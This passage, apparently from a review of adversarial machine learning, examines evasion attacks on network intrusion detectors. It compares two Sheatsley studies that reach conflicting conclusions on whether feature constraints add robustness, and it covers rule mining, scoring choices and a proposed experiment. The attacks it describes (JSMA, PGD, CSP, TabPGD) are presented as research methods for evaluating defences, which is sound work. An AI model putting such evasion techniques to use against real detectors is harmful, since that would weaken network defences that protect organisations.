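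It is also hard to reconcile with Sheatsley and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, since many such examples should also survive an update to one of those networks. But the JSMA that Sheatsley and colleagues used makes fewer and larger changes than the attacks in the retraining study, and larger changes may be less sensitive to small shifts in the model.

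Retraining does not remove the weakness either. An attacker who obtains the new parameters can compute new perturbations, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect blind changes to be as effective as before. Their experiment covers three days and alters records directly, so it does not measure how quickly an attack with real packets would become outdated.

### The case for testing records anyway

Experiments with packets take much more work than experiments on records. Han and colleagues had to build a test environment for each capture and choose separate measures of harm for each attack, which they call "straightforward but tedious". Sheatsley and colleagues could run more than 17 million attempts on NSL-KDD records in a single experiment. Tests on records are also easier to repeat exactly, because anyone with the same data, model and random seed should get the same result. On a live network, delays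 vary from run to run.

Researchers sometimes have only summaries of connections. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these summaries are practical to store and avoid the privacy problems of packet contents. An organisation may therefore keep or share the summaries without the packets, in which case researchers cannot replay the traffic.

Some 2026 papers state the limits of their own tests. elShehaby and Matrawy describe their attack as feature-space manipulation with full knowledge of the model. They chose it as the strongest attack to test against the simplest form of retraining. Rajhans and Khawarev and Zaro also concede that their attacks may change records in ways a real attacker could not.

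A test on records can sometimes still rule out real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack on an object can exist only if some legal perturbation of its features also fools the model. If none exists, the attacker has no reason to search for packets. To show that none exists, the tester has to search every legal perturbation, and the rules must allow everything that real traffic can do. Zaro's exact search of tree-based models meets the first requirement but not the second, because its mask freezes flag counts that extra packets would change.

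A successful attack on a feature record can help find an attack that works in real traffic, though it does not prove that one exists. Han and colleagues' software first finds feature values that should pass as benign, then searches for packets whose features come close to those values. This usually raised the evasion rate by 10–20% compared with aiming for the features of ordinary benign traffic, and by more than 90% for fuzzing.

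## Why the studies disagree

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that constraints gave models of network traffic no extra robustness, then concluded in 2021 that constraints do make models more robust. Both studies attacked small neural networks trained on NSL-KDD but differed in almost everything else. The later study used PGD and a new attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP).

| | 2020 | 2021 |
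|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD features | 41 | 11 |
| Source of the rules | Protocols chosen by the researchers, permitted values taken from the data | Learned from the data |
| Attack | Adaptive JSMA | PGD and CSP |
| Enforcement of the rules | During the search | By a solver afterwards |
| Attacker's goal | The label "benign" | Any wrong label |
| Comparison | Attacks on images | The same attacks without the rules |

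Both conclusions could be true because the comparisons differ. Suppose PGD fools a model on 90% of records, but on only 50% when its outputs must satisfy the constraints, and a different attack designed for those constraints succeeds on 95%. The 2021 comparison would show that the constraints cut PGD's success rate by 40 percentage points, while the 2020 comparison would show that the model is as vulnerable as an image classifier. The 2021 paper also claims that constrained domains are more robust than images, but its experiments include no images.

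### Learning rules from records

In 2020, the researchers decided that the protocol should restrict the other features. For each protocol, a program then permitted every value that occurred with it at least once in the training data. In 2021, they used an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every rule it can form from the features' values and deletes any rule that a record breaks.

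Sheatsley and colleagues give an example with two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services: SSH (remote login), DNS (domain-name lookups) and NTP (clock synchronisation). The four records in the data are TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP.

Each possible rule lists one protocol and either one or two services. A record obeys the rule if it has the listed protocol or one of the listed services. Two protocols and six sets of services give 12 possible rules. The rule "TCP or SSH", for example, fails because the record of UDP with DNS has neither. The four records eliminate ten rules and leave two:

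$$(\text{protocol} = \text{TCP} \;\lor\; \text{service} \in \{\text{DNS}, \text{NTP}\}) \;\land\; (\text{protocol} = \text{UDP} \;\lor\; \text{service} \in \{\text{SSH}, \text{DNS}\})$$

The symbol ∨ means "or". The left rule prevents a UDP flow from using SSH, and the right one prevents a TCP flow from using NTP. Together they accept the four combinations in the data and reject the other two. The simpler method from 2020 would give the same result here.

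The rule about NTP is doubtful, though, because an appendix to the same paper gives NTP as an example of a service that can use either protocol. If the appendix is right, the algorithm forbids TCP with NTP only because none of the four records combined them.

### Soundness and completeness

A set of rules is sound if every record it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts every possible record. An empty set of rules is complete because it rejects nothing, but it also accepts impossible records. A set that rejects everything is sound, but it is useless because it rejects the possible records too.

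Unsound rules make an attack look more dangerous than it is, because they let some impossible records count as successes. Incomplete rules exclude some records that an attacker could send, so the measured success is too low.

Valiant's algorithm can produce rules whose strictness depends on k, the number of values each rule lists for each feature. A rule that lists more values is easier to obey, but the algorithm may keep many more such rules, and together they reject more records. Sheatsley and colleagues show this with two features, one with values A to D and the other with values 1 to 4. Only four of the 16 combinations occur in their data: A4, B4, C4 and D1.

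| k | Possible rules | Rules that survive | Combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

With k = 1, the only surviving rule is "D or 4", which accepts the four observed combinations and three new ones. With k = 3, each possible rule rejects exactly one combination and survives unless that combination occurs in the data. Together, the 12 surviving rules therefore reject all 12 combinations missing from the data.

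An algorithm has only memorised the data if the rules it learns allow nothing except existing records. An attacker who had to obey those rules could submit only copies of these records and could fool the model only on the ones it already gets wrong, so almost any model would look robust.

### The most lenient setting

Sheatsley and colleagues set k to 1 in their experiments to test the "worst-case adversary", the one with the most freedom. If constraints stopped even this attacker, stricter constraints could only make the model safer.

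However, this setting cannot learn the rules in their own example. With k = 1, a rule can list only one service, and the four records eliminate all six such rules, so UDP with SSH would count as legal.

For features with only two values, the setting has the opposite problem. Listing one value out of two is the same as listing all but one, so the most lenient setting is also the one that memorises the data. Suppose each flow has few or many bytes and few or many errors, and no flow in the data has many of both. The rule "few bytes or few errors" remains, and it rejects only that combination.

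Most of the NSL-KDD features in the experiment seem to have been like this. A clustering program divided the continuous features into ranges, because the algorithm needs a limited number of values. It found 18 ranges, an average of two for each of the nine continuous features. A tenth feature is binary, and the eleventh, connection status, has 11 values. If the first ten features have two values each, there would be 11,264 possible rules, close to the roughly 10,000 the paper reports.

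If so, the ten two-valued features can form 1,024 patterns. Any pattern that never occurs in the data is illegal, and a pattern that occurs with only one status is legal only with that status. The attacker would have had far less freedom than "worst-case" suggests, because many of the "illegal" records may have been possible but absent from the data.

### Rules from data and rules from people

The learned rules also rejected some genuine test records, including 1.7% of those in NSL-KDD, which supports the same conclusion. The algorithm had learned those rules from the training data alone. When it used all the records, the number of rules fell from 5,874 to 5,330 on NSL-KDD and from 2,143 to 1,995 on the phishing data, presumably because some test records violated the rules that disappeared.

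Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules for their attacks from all the records, so every original record satisfied them. But the rules can still reject legal records that nobody collected. An attacker deliberately creates unusual traffic, so the rules probably reject a larger share of an attacker's legal records than of ordinary ones. The rules can also reflect patterns specific to particular attacks, as the rule based on probing did.

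Faulty data can instead make the learned constraints too loose. Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after a single counterexample. If one corrupted log entry showed a UDP flow with a SYN flag, the algorithm could delete a correct rule and then accept impossible records.

Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this with mining software that tolerates a small share of violations. Their rules, called denial constraints, list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. One possible denial constraint for the invented flow record is

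$$\neg\,(p = p' \;\land\; m = m' \;\land\; t \neq t')$$

Here ¬ means "not", p, m and t are the packet count, mean packet size and total bytes of one flow, and the marked letters are the same features of another flow. The rule forbids two flows with the same count and mean but different totals. It would reject a flow of 10 packets with a mean of 110 bytes and a total of 1,000 only if the data contained a flow with the same count and mean but a different total, such as the correct 1,100. Tolerating violations also has a drawback, since a rule that is nearly always true can reject rare but genuine traffic.

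Experts can write an equation like this without any data, but they can also forget rules. Protocol standards are more thorough about what a packet should contain, but they do not cover features that monitoring software creates, such as the share of refused connections in the past two seconds. Attackers can also send packets that no normal program would. NSL-KDD has a feature called "land" for packets whose source and destination have the same address and port. A rule written for ordinary traffic might forbid such packets, but they exist, and the learned rules correctly included the constraint that they never receive a reply.

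Rules from any source can become outdated. The 1990s traffic behind NSL-KDD would have contained no web traffic over UDP, so rules mined from it forbid this combination. But HTTP/3, the current version of the web's main protocol, runs over UDP.

Most researchers who enforce relations between features write the rules themselves. Of the 53 studies in the systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), 44 consider in some way whether the altered records are feasible.

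| Constraints in the 53 studies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Types and ranges of single features | 38 |
| Features that must not change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| Relations enforced by explicit rules | 19 |
| Relations left to a model or another indirect method | 13 |

The last two groups overlap. Of the 19 studies with explicit rules, 14 took them from domain knowledge and five, including the 2021 study, extracted them from data. One of the five also inspected the rules by hand. The indirect methods are mostly generative models, and Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

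### Eleven features instead of 41

Learning the rules took only 180 seconds on NSL-KDD because Sheatsley and colleagues had cut the dataset to 11 features. The running time grows with the number of possible rules, which at least doubles with each additional feature. Even if the other 30 features had only two values each, the same computation would take about a billion times as long, or roughly 6,000 years.

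The cut removed the protocol and service features. All the rules from 2020 depend on the protocol, so none of them could apply in 2021. The two studies therefore use the same dataset but have no constraints in common. Both papers give the rule that UDP flows have no TCP flags as an example, but the later experiment did not use it.

The cut also removed the features the attacker favoured in 2020, the IRC service and the count of operations on access control files. Their removal could therefore explain part of the apparent robustness in 2021. However, the smaller model was also less accurate, which may have made it easier to fool.

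Six of the 11 features are rates calculated over several connections, such as the share that the other machine refused. A real attacker can control these only indirectly, but the 2021 experiment let the attack change them directly, which made its attacker stronger than a real one. The attacker was weaker in another respect, because every feature had to stay within the range observed for its original class of traffic. The main experiments of 2020 had no such limit. This extra restriction may explain some of the difficulty that the later study attributes to the domain's rules.

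### Repair during and after the search

The 2020 attack repairs conflicts while it is still searching, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) made corrections only after the attack had finished.

Their solver uses DPLL, a method that picks a value for one feature, works out what this implies for the others, and tries another value if it finds a contradiction. It stops at the first combination that satisfies all the rules, without checking whether the model still gives a wrong label. Ben-Tov and colleagues also use a solver, but guide it towards repairs that preserve the wrong label.

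The 2021 solver could change only two of the 11 features. This limit shortens the search and makes the record more likely to still fool the model. But the solver fails if PGD has moved a record into a pattern that does not occur in the data and the nearest legal pattern differs in more than two features, even when that legal pattern would also fool the model.

CSP avoids many of these failures because it changes only one feature at a time. It scores each feature as the Adaptive JSMA does, but adds a minus sign if lowering the feature would help the attack. In the earlier example, the number of failed logins would score −0.20 instead of 0.20. CSP picks the feature whose score is furthest from zero, then raises it if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. To cause any wrong label instead of a particular one, it uses the correct class in place of the target and reverses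 the signs of the derivatives.

The form of the rules helps explain why CSP produced far fewer illegal records than PGD. Each rule lists one value or range for each of the 11 features, and a record obeys the rule if it matches at least one of them. If a record matches on three features, the attack has to change all three to break the rule. PGD can do this much more easily than CSP because it changes nearly all the continuous features at once.

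Other rules would favour CSP less. If total bytes must equal packets times mean size, changing only one of the three always breaks the rule. An attack that changes one feature at a time would have to repair the record after each step. CSP's low rate of illegal records may therefore not carry over to datasets with many such equations.

The accuracy gain that Sheatsley and colleagues report came from applying the rules to PGD's outputs, and they report no comparable gain for CSP. The attack that copes better with constraints is the more relevant test of whether constraints protect a model.

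Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this point more directly. They kept rules from Valiant's algorithm but used TabPGD, their own attack for mixed features. It produced a record that satisfied the rules and fooled the model in up to 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the earlier attack. However, they found that records satisfying these rules often could not exist, so the true rate may be below 87.6%.

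### How scoring changes the result

Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) counted an attack as successful if the model labelled the altered record "benign". They divided the number of successes by the number of records attacked, leaving out records that the model already labelled benign before the attack. The score did not include a separate check that the altered record was legal, because the attack was supposed to guarantee this.

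The 2021 study measured the model's accuracy on all the altered records. It counted any wrong label as an error, even when the model mistook one kind of attack for another. It counted records that were still illegal after the solver had tried to repair them as correctly classified.

An invented tally shows how much these choices matter. An attack alters 100 malicious records that the model originally classified correctly, with these results:

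- 30 records are legal, and the model labels them benign.
- 15 are legal, and the model assigns them to the wrong attack family.
- 15 are legal, and the model still classifies them correctly.
- 40 are illegal, the solver cannot repair them, and the model labels them benign.

| Definition of success | Successes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, legal or not | 85 of 100 | 85 |
| Any wrong label, after discarding illegal records | 45 of 60 | 75 |
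| Labelled benign, legal or not | 70 of 100 | 70 |
| Legal, with any wrong label | 45 of 100 | 45 |
| Legal and labelled benign | 30 of 100 | 30 |

The success rate can be anything from 30% to 85% for the same model and the same altered records. Under the 2021 rules, enforcing the constraints would raise the model's accuracy from 15% to 55%, and the whole 40-point gain would come from the illegal records.

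Counting these records as correct is defensible, because an impossible record is not a real attack. Nishad and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which an attack succeeds only if the altered record is both legal and misclassified. But the original flows may still be vulnerable. Suppose a better search finds legal records that fool the model for 35 of the 40 flows. Accuracy then falls from 55% to 20%, and the constraints seem to add five points instead of 40, even though the model and the rules have not changed.

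In the 2021 results, the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's outputs for the phishing data, so the model would have scored about 40% even if it had misclassified every legal record. On NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues say that accuracy rose when they ran PGD for many iterations, because the solver could repair fewer of the results. So at least part of the robustness reported on NSL-KDD, the dataset that the two studies share, came from failed repairs.

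Accuracy under attack also reflects mistakes that the model would make without any attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that this accuracy and the attack's success rate add up to 100% only if the model classified all the original records correctly. The 2021 model for NSL-KDD had an accuracy of 70%. If an attack lowered this to 35%, it would have fooled the model on half of the records the model originally got right. Its success rate would be 50%, not 65%, because the model already misclassified 30% of the records before the attack.

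The difference in the attacker's goal cannot explain the conflict. The 2020 study required the attacker to get the label "benign", which is harder than causing any error, yet it reported more success.

### An experiment that could settle the question

An easy first step would be to swap the attacks. Researchers could run the Adaptive JSMA on the 11 features with the learned rules, adapting its repair step to them, and run PGD with the solver on all 41 features with the protocol rules. If each attack's results stayed about the same, the search would matter more than the rules. If they changed to match the other attack's earlier results, the rules would matter more. Someone would probably have to rewrite the software first, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks they reviewed and list none for either of these two.

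A full test would use the same records, trained model, controllable features and scoring throughout. It would compare the strongest available attacks with and without the rules, since the difference between PGD and a repaired version of PGD mainly measures how well PGD works with repairs. Each constrained attack should be designed for the rules, whether it repairs records during the attack, penalises violations or uses a genetic search. Both the constrained and unconstrained attacks should be able to switch a feature fully from one category to another, so that the unconstrained attack does not miss legal changes that the constrained one can make.

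The researchers would check both the written and the mined rules, then repeat the test with both sets. Genuine records that the miner had not seen would help test completeness, and records that experts had made impossible would help test soundness.

The simplest scoring method would start with malicious records that the model detects and count a success only if the altered version is legal and labelled benign. Failed repairs need a separate column. For some models, such as those built from decision trees, an exact search could show which of these failures occurred because no legal adversarial example exists within the budget. If the best attacks did almost as well with the rules as without them, the constraints would offer little protection. A large gap that remained after an exact search would show real protection, at least for that model and those rules.

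Some recent work comes close to parts of this design. TabularBench, a benchmark that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, discards adversarial examples that break the constraints. Djilani and colleagues showed how much the choice of model matters by applying the same attack and constraints to nine models. Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison is the closest match for the disagreement between the 2020 and 2021 studies, because it varied both the rules and the attack. However, they used phishing pages to test whether the altered records could really exist. A similar test for network data would have to include packets as well as records.
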